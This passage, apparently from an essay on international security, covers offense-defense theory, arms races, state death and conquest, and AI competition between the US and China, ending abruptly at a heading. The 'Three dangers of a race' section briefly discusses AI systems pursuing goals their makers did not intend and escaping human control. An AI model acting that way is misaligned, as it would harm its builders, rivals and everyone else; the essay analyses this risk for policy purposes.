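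Fearon reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Europe by looking at how wars were fought. He takes long wars of attrition as a sign that defence was strong, and short wars with decisive battles as a sign that attack was strong. By this standard, defence was stronger from 1648 to 1789 than from 1815 to 1914, yet wars were more frequent in the earlier period. He argues this is because strong defences make war less risky for rulers. If defence is strong, a king with ten provinces and an even chance of winning a war may lose one province. If attack is strong, he may lose all ten and his throne, so he has more reason to avoid fighting.

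Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers have argued for caution on the grounds that conquest was easy. Fearon himself grants that two facts support the usual theory: neighbours fight much more often than distant states, and great powers have been at peace with one another since they acquired nuclear weapons.

Fearon also objects to including alliances in the balance. Saying that peace lasts when states unite to stop aggressors comes close to saying that it lasts when states act to preserve it. The criticism is fair, although Van Evera's ratings for military conditions alone also match the amount of war fairly well outside 1890–1918.

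Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined four changes in military technology since 1850 (railways, new artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons) rather than rating whole periods. He found that technology occasionally favours attack or defence, but that leaders' beliefs about this have little effect on the likelihood of war. He did not test Van Evera's claims about alliances or geography.

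### Do arms races lead to war?

Researchers have used statistics to test whether disputes are more likely to become wars if the two sides have been racing to arm. In 1979 Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that came with an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) led to war. Of the other 71, only 3 (4 per cent) did.

Wallace had counted many pairs of enemies in the world wars as separate cases, which made a few large wars look like many. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such cases and measured arms races differently. He found that a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that ten of the thirteen wars in his study began without one. Susan Sample later found that build-ups made escalation more likely before 1945 but not afterwards, perhaps because of nuclear weapons.

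Even a strong correlation between arms races and wars would not show that arms races cause wars, because governments also arm when they already expect to fight. It also would not show how many arms races are spirals, because military budgets may rise in the same way whether two frightened states are reacting to each other or one state is preparing an attack and the other is preparing to resist it.

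### How to recognise a spiral

Nobody can therefore say what share of wars began as spirals. Pure spirals seem to be rare among major wars, but fear often worsens a conflict that has other causes. The war of June 1967 may be closer to a pure spiral than most. Egypt moved troops into Sinai after the Soviet Union falsely reported that Israel was about to attack Syria. Israel feared an Egyptian attack and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a few hours. But Egypt had also closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, which Israel had long said it would treat as an act of war.

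The timing of a build-up is one clue to whether a conflict is a spiral. Germany built Tirpitz's fleet to a plan its parliament had put into law years earlier, whereas Britain ordered extra battleships in 1909 in response to news from Germany. The offers a government refuses are another clue. A government that turns down terms that would make it safe probably wants something besides safety, though it may not trust the other side to keep to those terms.

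Restraint by one side can provide better evidence. After Gorbachev began to withdraw Soviet tanks from eastern Europe, NATO did not take advantage, and in 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft across the continent. By contrast, after Britain and France let Hitler take Czechoslovakia's fortified borderlands in 1938, he occupied Prague within six months. This made his aims much clearer to Britain and France, but by then Czechoslovakia had lost its independence.

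## Which states and peoples were destroyed, and what protected the rest

Waltz writes in *Theory of International Politics* that "the death rate among states" is "remarkably low" (p. 137), and that strong states may leave weak ones alone because the weak do not matter (p. 113). He also warns that states which look after themselves badly expose themselves to danger and suffer for it, so a reader might expect weak states in general to meet the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1939. But when he compared six countries with five large companies, he said he would bet on the countries, perhaps even on Uganda, as likelier to be around in a hundred years. One of the six was the Soviet Union, which lasted another twelve years. Ford, IBM, Shell and Unilever, which were among the companies, are still in business.

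If weak states survive mainly because other states don't bother to attack them, self-help explains little of their survival. If hardly any state dies, as Rendall also objected, competition has few chances to remove the careless ones. How serious this problem is depends on how often states have died and whether the careless ones died first.

### How often states die, and which ones

Tanisha Fazal, an American political scientist, was the first to study state death systematically. Her *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) reports that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, in a world with about a third as many states as now. That is roughly one state in 200 each year. At that rate, a state would have about a 40 per cent chance of disappearing within a century, and today's world would lose about one state a year. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently.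 Others merged with a neighbour more or less willingly, as Bavaria did when it joined the German Empire in 1871. Nearly half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's 2007 book, *State Death*.

So before 1945 the death rate was not remarkably low, and it was high enough for selection to work if deaths fell mainly on states that neglected their defences. To find out whether they did, Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, used event history analysis, which follows each state from year to year and estimates how its power, alliances or location changes its chance of dying in the next year. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Power was only tenuously related to survival.

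Fazal's explanation of why rivals take over buffer states resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Both rivals might be content with an independent country between them, but each would rather take it than see the other take it, and a promise to leave it alone binds neither.

Waltz's account of competition is harder to defend if location decides which states are destroyed. The survivors need not be the states that were most careful, and other states can't learn much from them, because a government can copy the Prussian general staff but not Portugal's position on the edge of Europe.

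Weakness can still endanger a state, even though power and survival are only weakly linked. Almost every state that died by conquest was weaker than its conqueror. But great powers fight more wars and make more dangerous enemies, and some of them died too. Germany and Japan died in 1945 by Fazal's definition, when the Allies took over their foreign policy. Meanwhile most of the Latin American republics, which were much weaker, kept their independence. Suppose that 10 of 100 weak states and 1 of 10 great powers die. The death rates are the same, so a statistical test will find no link between power and survival, even though a stronger enemy conquered every state that died.

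### Poland and its neighbours

Poland is the best-known buffer state to be destroyed. In the mid-eighteenth century it was one of the largest countries in Europe, but any member of its parliament could block a law, and it had fewer than 20,000 soldiers when Prussia had about 150,000. Russia already controlled much of what the Polish government did and was in no hurry to divide the country.

The trouble began further south, where Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire. Its gains alarmed Austria so much that war between Austria and Russia seemed possible. Frederick II of Prussia wanted to stay out of such a war and to acquire the Polish land that separated two parts of his kingdom. He promoted a bargain under which Russia took less from the Ottomans and all three powers took Polish land as compensation. In 1772 they took nearly a third of Poland's territory and over a third of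 its people.

What remained of Poland then did what a structural realist would advise. Its parliament voted to raise an army of 100,000, made an alliance with Prussia, and in May 1791 adopted a constitution that abolished the veto. Russia invaded a year later, before the new army was ready. Prussia refused to honour the alliance and took a share of Poland in 1793. After a failed uprising, the three neighbours divided the rest in 1795.

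Poland's attempt to catch up after decades of neglect hastened its destruction, because its neighbours had tolerated it only while it was weak. Waltz can fairly blame the neglect, but a state in that position may have no safe way to start helping itself.

The partitions also fit Bull's view that a balance among strong states need not protect weak ones. Britain and France, which had colonies on either side of Siam, instead agreed in 1896 to keep its central river basin independent. Siam lost a good deal of land around its edges but survived.

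Poland returned in 1918, after the three empires that had divided it collapsed. Fazal finds that about half the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance made this more likely. But a state's eventual return does little for the people who live without it in the meantime, as Poles did for 123 years.

### Why conquest became rarer after 1945

Violent state death nearly stopped after the Second World War. If it had continued at the earlier rate, dozens more states would have died. North Vietnam did take over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, before an American-led coalition drove it out the following February. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as state deaths, because both countries lost control of their foreign policy, although they kept their borders.

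Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest, a shared standard that forbids states to take each other's territory by force. The United States helped write it into the UN Charter and has often enforced it. Fazal thinks most governments follow it for practical reasons. Some want no more land, others fear punishment, and others would rather not reopen territorial disputes because they think such disputes cause wars.

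After 1945, strong states kept invading weak ones but seldom changed their borders, which supports this explanation. The Soviet Union overthrew the Hungarian government in 1956 and installed another without claiming any of Hungary. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia, apart from some disputed islands. If war had just become too expensive, we might expect fewer invasions overall. But a puppet government may be cheaper to run than a hostile province, so even a conqueror with no respect for the norm might prefer one.

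The political scientist Dan Altman doubts that the norm did much. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he used new data on attempted conquests and found that attempts on whole states became rare, while attempts on parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Now they more often seize a small area, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hope that the victim will not go to war over it. This is called a fait accompli. In the winter of 1998–99, for example, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts near Kargil in Kashmir that Indian troops had left because of the snow.

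India fought to get them back, and Argentina made a similar mistake about Britain when it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. *Dan Altman* (Dickey Center, 2026), a notice of Altman's later book, says that such miscalculations have started many of the wars since 1945. The book covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and finds that the motives often involved prestige, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. Conquests like these fit poorly with the idea that states take land to be safer.

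Altman argues that a norm against taking territory should have reduced small seizures as well as large ones. Seizures of small, thinly populated and undefended places have not declined, so he thinks governments are avoiding war rather than conquest itself. He believes conquest changed because war became rarer, whereas Fazal argues that the norm made war rarer. Altman's argument is good but not conclusive, because other states may enforce the norm against large seizures and overlook small ones. Whoever is right, a weak state today is much more likely to lose a small outlying territory, such as a reef, than its capital.

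Douglas Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) counts as a state any organisation that governs a populated territory, whether or not other governments recognise it. The unrecognised ones, which Lemke calls territorial contenders, include Somaliland and rebel movements that keep the government out of part of a country. Including them gives far more state deaths to study. In this larger set, strength is again unrelated to survival, and states that win wars do not last longer.

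The chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) confirms that buffer states die more often, partly because they are more likely to lose wars. It finds no evidence for the obvious alternative explanation, that disputes over land are the real cause. Fazal's main result has therefore held up when tested on a very different set of cases.

Fazal's claim about the norm has less support. In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), another chapter of the book, Lemke finds that death became less likely after 1945 only for territorial contenders, which is odd because the norm is supposed to protect sovereign states. Earlier work found an improvement for recognised states, and Lemke argues that it is missing here because the book covers only the developing world, leaving out Europe and other rich regions. This is somewhat plausible, since Germany and the Soviet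 Union overran about a dozen European countries in 1939–41 alone, and nothing like that has happened there since. But Europe after 1945 also had nuclear weapons and two large alliances, so the norm's separate effect is hard to isolate there.

Gleditsch, a conflict specialist at the University of Essex, thinks Lemke's findings fit Bull's idea of a society with rules better than they fit realism. That seems right for the findings on strength, but Bull hardly had in mind a norm that helps only the unrecognised, and the finding that living between two rivals is dangerous fits realism well. Gleditsch also questions Lemke's definition, under which a state dies if a rebel movement that held territory takes over the government. Many of the deaths Lemke counts therefore happened in civil wars, and may be poor evidence of the danger from foreign armies.

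### What the lists of states leave out

The Correlates of War project's standard list of states includes a country before 1920 only if it had at least half a million people and permanent diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. The list therefore leaves out most of the kingdoms that Europeans conquered in Africa, so their conquest does not raise the recorded rate of state death. Missions also mattered at the time. Fazal notes that African and Asian countries that had only trade agreements with the colonial powers were more likely to die than countries that hosted their embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but sent no diplomatic missions, and it later annexed all three.

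The colonial powers treated each other differently. According to Goettlich's *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (2025), no European state conquered territory from another's established colonies between 1815 and 1914. A list by the political scientist Kalevi Holsti has eighteen wars within Europe in that period and none between European empires over their colonies, although 14 per cent of wars among Europeans in the previous century had involved colonial competition. Goettlich attributes the change to rules among European governments, which thought of one another as civilised, drew exact borders between their colonies, and accepted that nobody should cross them by force. They did not extend these rules to people they considered barbarous. The rules did not protect the Ottoman Empire either. The great powers promised in 1856 to respect its territory, then repeatedly took pieces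 of it.

Goettlich tests the argument on two crises that nearly led to war. In 1885 Russian troops beat an Afghan force near Panjdeh, in territory that Britain had promised to defend. Russia insisted that it had not crossed into Afghanistan, a joint commission kept surveying the border throughout the crisis, and Russia gave up other land to keep Panjdeh. At Fashoda in 1898, Britain and France both argued at length that they had a legal right to be there. Fashoda is weaker evidence because, as Goettlich accepts, France withdrew when it was in no position to fight Britain.

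A simpler explanation is that European states with colonial rivalries hardly fought each other anywhere in those years. Goettlich replies that this needs explaining too, since colonial quarrels had often spread to Europe in the eighteenth century. The rule was still fairly narrow. The United States took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898. Britain conquered two republics of Dutch-descended settlers in southern Africa, whom General Kitchener called savages with "a thin white veneer". After the great powers went to war in 1914, Germany's enemies took its colonies within a few years.

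German South West Africa, now Namibia, shows most clearly what this arrangement meant for people outside it. In January 1904 the Herero, a cattle-herding people, rebelled against settlers who were taking their land and animals, and killed more than a hundred settlers. Germany sent General Lothar von Trotha, who attacked the Herero at the Waterberg in August with about 1,500 riflemen, 30 artillery pieces and 12 machine guns. Most of the Herero escaped towards the desert, but his troops drove them into it and occupied the waterholes. In October he announced that his men would shoot any Herero man found in the colony, armed or not, and would drive out the women and children or fire on them.

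The government in Berlin made him withdraw the order in December, and the army put the survivors in camps. The Nama, who lived further south, had rebelled in October, and many ended up in the same camps. By the army's own figures, nearly half of about 17,000 prisoners died there. A common estimate is that 65,000 of 80,000 Herero and 10,000 of 20,000 Nama died. Nobody had taken a proper census before the war, and published estimates for the Herero range from about 24,000 to 100,000. Germany acknowledged in 2021 that it had committed genocide.

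Outside powers did little to restrain Germany. Britain ruled the neighboring Cape Colony and was becoming Germany's main rival at sea, but it did not use the rebellion to weaken Germany. In September 1907 Cape police, working with a German officer, hunted down and killed Jakob Morenga, one of the best commanders on the Nama side. Germany also kept fighting despite losing about 1,500 soldiers, roughly half of them to disease, and spending nearly 600 million marks on a colony that had never covered its costs.

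Lists of recognised states have gaps after 1945 as well. East Timor declared its independence from Portugal in November 1975, and Indonesia invaded nine days later. At least 100,000 of East Timor's about 650,000 people died as a result of the occupation. Because hardly any governments had recognised East Timor, few counts of state death include its conquest. Most governments never recognised Indonesia's rule either, so the territory's status remained unresolved until Indonesia's government weakened in 1998. East Timor became independent in 2002.

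A rule that protects a state can also leave its people worse off. Fazal cites work by the political scientist Boaz Atzili on rulers who no longer have to worry about losing territory. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could neglect his army and concentrate on enriching himself because nobody was likely to annex the country. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has kept its borders since 1960, but by some estimates several million of its people have died as a result of war since the 1990s.

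### Ukraine, Venezuela and Greenland

The war in Ukraine is the largest test of the rule against conquest since 1945. In spring 2022 Fazal argued that if Russia replaced the Ukrainian government with a puppet, that would be terrible for Ukrainians but would not challenge the rule itself. In Fazal's view, the rule would be weaker if Russia absorbed Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk and other states accepted it, and close to dead if Russia took the whole country. Fazal also warned that accepting a small conquest might do more harm in the long run than rejecting a big one, and thought the mild response to the seizure of Crimea in 2014 had probably emboldened Putin.

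The actual outcome lies between the second and the third. Russia has declared five Ukrainian regions its own, including Crimea, and at the start of 2026 it held about a fifth of the country. In October 2022 the UN General Assembly rejected the latest annexations by 143 votes to 5. Western governments imposed sanctions and sent Ukraine many weapons, but because Russia has nuclear weapons, they did not send troops to fight, as the United States had done for Kuwait. By the end of 2025 the United States was pressing Ukraine to make peace by giving up land that Russia had not captured.

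The rule did not deter Russia. It may have helped Ukraine get support, although European governments near Russia had strong reasons of their own to provide it. Ukraine is still independent mainly because its army and people fought much better than Putin expected.

Goettlich argues that even a peace that gave Russia land would not bring back a world without limits on conquest. Most governments, including Russia's, still say they support territorial integrity, but some treat it as one principle to weigh against others, such as self-determination. Russia could hardly use self-determination to justify taking Mongolia, where few Russians live, but this limit would do little to protect Kazakhstan or Estonia, where many do.

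In January 2026 the United States, the state that had done most to uphold the rule, bombed Caracas and other places in Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York to stand trial. President Trump said that the United States would "run Venezuela" for a time, but Maduro's own vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president and began to make concessions over oil under American pressure. The United States did not annex any territory or occupy the country. Judging by the first weeks afterwards, Venezuela became more dependent but survived as a state.

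The US attack on Venezuela was still a serious breach of the UN Charter, and other governments did little about it. Rajkovic (2026), in *Welcome Back to the Rule of Guns and Lawyers*, compares two statements by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In 2022 she called the invasion of Ukraine a clash between the rule of law and the rule of the gun. After the attack on Venezuela she said the European Union was "closely monitoring the situation" and that any solution must respect international law. Rajkovic, a professor of international law, thinks legal argument now makes force easier to use. The criminal charges against Maduro, for instance, allowed the United States to present a military attack as an arrest.

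Bull saw such excuses as a sign that rules still matter, and both views may be right. The charges probably helped the United States get away with the attack, but a government that says it came to arrest one man will find it somewhat harder to justify staying.

Greenland has about 57,000 people and governs itself within the Danish kingdom. The United States could occupy its main towns in a day or two, and for much of 2025 Trump refused to rule out force. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs against Denmark and seven other European countries that had sided with Denmark. On 21 January he said he would not use force, and he dropped the tariff threat after announcing the outline of a deal with the head of NATO. Denmark and Greenland agreed to talk but said sovereignty was not for sale.

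The United States had reasons besides the rule against conquest not to seize Greenland. A 1951 treaty already allows it to keep bases there, so conquest would have added little to its security. Conquest would also have wrecked NATO and started a trade war with Europe. Goettlich had written two months earlier that it would strain credulity to imagine the United States using Ukraine as a precedent for conquering Greenland. Trump cited American security rather than Ukraine, and that reason could justify taking a great many places.

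### Six restraints on the strong

Most weak states have survived, and six restraints may help explain why. The restraints often operate together, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

1. Rivalry among strong states gives each of them a reason to keep a weak country out of the others' hands. It helped Siam, and it helped Cuba, which the United States promised not to invade in 1962 as part of its bargain with the Soviet Union. But the statistics point the other way, since Fazal and Lemke both find that states between two rivals die more often than others. Rivalry seems to protect a weak state best when the rivals can't agree on how to divide it, and when each could stop the other from seizing it quickly.

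2. War and occupation are expensive, above all where the inhabitants resist. Altman's finding that states now prefer empty and undefended places is good evidence that this matters. Fazal adds that few occupations have achieved their long-term political aims. The Soviet Union lost about 15,000 soldiers in Afghanistan before it left in 1989. The restraint is weaker when a conqueror ignores the expense, as Germany did in South West Africa, or reduces it by driving out or killing the people who would resist. Fazal notes that states trying to annex land often attack civilians for this purpose.

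3. A conqueror may want the inhabitants alive because they work and pay taxes. In 1941 and 1942 Germany extracted more than a third of France's national income, which it could not have done from an empty country. Theodor Leutwein, the governor of South West Africa, objected to destroying the Herero on the grounds that the colony needed them as herders and labourers. He lost the argument to Trotha, and when it later prevailed the survivors became forced labourers. So the value of a population can discourage mass killing, but it makes conquest more attractive. It offers little protection to people whose land is worth more to the conqueror than their work, as many Native Americans found.

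4. The ability to retaliate seems to protect a state best when it includes nuclear weapons. No state that has them has lost its independence to an invader. There have been only about ten such states, and several of them would be hard to conquer anyway, but the contrast among the enemies of the United States is suggestive. American forces captured Saddam Hussein and Maduro, who had no nuclear weapons, and have left North Korea's Kim Jong Un alone. Nuclear weapons are less useful against small attacks, as Britain found in the Falklands and India at Kargil. Ordinary military strength appears to protect states less reliably, given its weak link with survival in both Fazal's and Lemke's data.

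5. Rules can protect a weak state if strong ones are willing to enforce them. Kuwait is the clearest success, although the coalition that freed it also cared about oil. The near disappearance of annexed countries since 1945 fits this explanation, and so does the way that strong states have turned to changing governments instead of borders. Altman's and Lemke's results are reasons to doubt that the rule did most of the work, and nuclear weapons, the Cold War and freer trade all arrived at about the same time. The colonial record suggests a further limit, which is that rules protect only those whom the enforcers regard as entitled to them.

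6. Indifference is what Waltz had in mind when he wrote that the weak may be left alone. It is probably common, but it is hard to study because a conquest that nobody considered leaves no records. The Transvaal, one of the two settler republics that Britain conquered, comes close to an experiment. Britain annexed it in 1877, lost a battle to its settlers at Majuba Hill in 1881, and gave them back their self-government because it did not think the country worth a bigger war. Five years later prospectors found the world's richest goldfield there. When war broke out again in 1899, Britain lost several battles in the first few months and responded by sending more troops, over 400,000 in all. Historians disagree about how directly the gold caused that war, but in 1881 one defeat had been enough to make Britain leave.

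## Whether AI rivalry among leading states is a security dilemma

Nuclear weapons and rivalry between great powers have protected some weak states, and advanced AI could affect both. The leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China, whose governments each say they want the technology for prosperity and security. Even if both are sincere, they may alarm each other, as Jervis's peaceful neighbours did. The severity of the dilemma depends on Jervis's two conditions: whether states can tell defensive AI from offensive AI, and whether AI makes attacking easier than defending.

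### Why AI is hard to count

When Gorbachev withdrew tank divisions from eastern Europe, Western governments could count the tanks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting". Outsiders can estimate how many advanced chips a country has, and satellites can photograph its data centres. But two laboratories with the same chips may build models of very different ability, and a country's best model may be unreleased. A finished model is also a large file that a spy could copy.

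A model good at finding flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into other people's computers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes need distinctive installations that inspectors can visit. Military and civilian AI are often the same systems running on the same machines, so an inspector who saw enough to check a treaty would also see military and commercial secrets.

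A recent discovery in cryptography shows how this could worry a rival. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose. Constantin (2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

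The companies describe the work as defensive. They say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they will move their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses in the first half of 2027. Keeping the methods secret also keeps them from criminals. But the Chinese government now knows that the American government has been told about weaknesses in cryptography that Chinese banks and ministries may also use. The American government could use that knowledge to protect its own networks, to read other countries' messages, or both, and the Chinese government could not verify a promise to use it only for protection. New standards would not fully solve the problem, because a spy agency can store encrypted messages today and read them once it has a method to decrypt them.

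A cautious Chinese government would respond by having its own laboratories look for such weaknesses, and American officials would then have the same worry. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The capability also appeared quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still said that AI systems lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, but the December discoveries concerned cryptography that was in use. A government that judged its rivals' capabilities by the February report would have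 been badly out of date within the year.

### How the balance can shift as investment grows

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that a technology may favour attackers when both sides invest a little in it and defenders when both invest a lot. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find the same share of them. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those it found and the defender missed.

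| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 25 |
| 90 per cent | 9 |
| 99 per cent | 1 |

When both sides get better tools for finding software flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because it finds more flaws while the defender still misses many of them. As the tools keep improving, the defender benefits, because few flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe think invasions can follow a similar pattern. If both armies are small, the defender can't cover a long frontier and the attacker can go around its troops, but if both are large, the defender can cover the whole front.

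The *International AI Safety Report* mentions an AI system that found 77 per cent of the flaws that competition organisers had planted in real software. If both sides did that well, they would already be past the peak, and the attacker in the example would have about 18 usable flaws. It might have fewer, because two sides using similar models would tend to find the same flaws. But the example assumes that defenders repair flaws immediately. Weaknesses in cryptography can take years to fix, because every bank, ministry and telephone that uses the old method has to replace it.

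Bengio and colleagues call the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace "critical but dynamic", and think it depends partly on who gets access to the best models and on what research governments and companies fund. One clear disadvantage for defenders is that a power station can't use a tool until somebody has shown that it is reliable, while an attacker can try anything. In August 2026 an open letter about AI and cyber defence urged people to use the "defenders' window". According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, within months. This fits the middle of the table, where defenders eventually do well but must first survive a dangerous period.

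### Drones in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, drones have mostly helped the side holding ground. Soldiers and vehicles that move in the open within several kilometres of the front are likely to be seen and hit, and Russia's larger army has advanced slowly and with heavy losses. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon guesses that advanced AI would strengthen this effect. Attackers have to leave cover and cross ground, so better surveillance and targeting should hurt them more than defenders.

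Azerbaijan, however, used drones to great effect when it attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The Armenians had few drones and outdated air defences, so the case resembles Germany's use of tanks in 1940. If AI develops quickly, such gaps between countries may matter more than whether the technology favours attack or defence once everybody has it.

Drones can also make surprise attacks far from the front easier. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred of them into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bombers, including types that can carry nuclear missiles, on several airfields. Jervis used bombers in the open on a few airfields as his example of the doubly dangerous world. People still steer most of the drones in this war, so it is better evidence about cheap, accurate weapons than about AI. But Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict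 and AI Risk*, think smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI, because great powers watch what works in them.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research, which would soon produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. He thought the first state to have it could gain an overwhelming military advantage, and that a dictatorship with that advantage might rule forever. He therefore thought the United States had to stay ahead for the sake of the free world.

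Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would allow the United States to be careful. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that a country two years ahead can spend six months making its systems safe, while a country one month ahead would lose its lead by doing so. Once safely in front, the United States could negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. President Trump gave a shorter, political version of the argument in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

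Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which governments don't know what their rivals' AI can do and may misjudge it. She favors faster and more open development because it could shorten that period and give everyone similar expectations. Her argument is attractive if development is open, but the December discoveries suggest that laboratories will keep some of their most important results secret, often for good reasons.

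### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues answer that in a race the United States might be overtaken or end up in a war, and that people might lose control of AI altogether.

The danger of being overtaken is the weakest part of their case, because a country that doesn't race can fall behind too. It matters mainly if American racing would make China try harder, which they argue it might. They think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that much of the talk of a race comes from American companies that would gain from it. If so, the United States could create the rival it fears, which would be a spiral in the strict sense. But China may be holding back partly because it is short of advanced chips, in which case its present behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with more.

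War could become more likely because each side might overestimate its strength or leave quick decisions to machines in a crisis. A state that expected its rival to pull far ahead might also consider preventive war, as Germany did before 1914. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would happen soon. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power to stop its computer research would be extraordinarily risky. They think a race would add most to the existing danger over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

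The third danger, which has no close parallel in earlier arms races, is that AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend. Developers under pressure have less time to discover this, and a race would also make governments more secretive and less willing to work together on safety. A badly designed battleship mainly endangers its own crew, but an AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it, its rival and everybody else.

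Rendall and colleagues also question whether an American lead would improve safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. The American government would have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. China would also have to let the United States reach superintelligence first. An American monopoly might also help a dictator take power in the United States.

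### Is this an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former American defence official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI competition is not an arms race, in which rivals raise military spending unusually fast in response to each other. He noted that military AI took up only a small part of defence budgets at the time, and that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with many military uses, rather than a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though many accept that it could include one in military uses.

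Scharre thought that competition could still produce a security dilemma, in which each military fields untested systems because it fears the other will do so first. He thought competition could also speed up fighting until people can no longer control it.

Spending on AI has grown greatly since 2021, but most of it comes from companies that want to sell products. They would build data centres even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely. Their spending resembles a large *g* in Richardson's equations, the part of a country's effort that does not depend on what its rival has. So reassurance alone would not stop the growth of AI, but it might affect how carefully companies test their models and how quickly armies use them, the choices that worried Scharre.

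### When self-interest favours a pause

Many people who accept these dangers still think a state would be foolish to stop on its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simple game. Two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*.

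Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. The model represents this by a safety level, *s*, of 0.85 for racing and 1 for pausing. The boost from racing is *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures technological uncertainty: the larger it is, the less a given advantage affects who wins. If *L* is the state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, it should pause when

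C ≥ WL(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1, if its rival pauses

C ≥ sWL(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1, if its rival races.

These thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9 for two evenly matched states when *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. The table gives one state's expected payoff at three values of *C*.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
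| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 3, it is a stag hunt, and each state should pause if it thinks the other is at least 48 per cent likely to pause. When *C* is 10, each should pause even if its rival races, because a second reckless competitor would only make a disaster more likely.

The result changes if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader should then pause, whatever its rival does, once *C* is above about 1.4, but the state behind should join it only if *C* is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader slows down for safety and the other state tries to overtake it, which is what advocates of racing fear. A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower threshold for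 evenly matched states drops from 1.6 to 0.8.

The model's assumptions favor pausing. In the model, a pause removes all the danger and one of the two states then builds superintelligence safely, so it describes careful development better than a permanent ban. The states also choose only once and never have to check whether the other has really paused, which would be difficult with a technology so hard to count.

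Still, the model shows why people who agree about the technology can disagree about policy. Someone who thinks losing control of AI would be about as bad as losing to China fits the first row, and someone who expects human extinction probably fits the third. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, and cite the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. But the trend has not all been in one direction, since Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025.

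### Deterrence by sabotage

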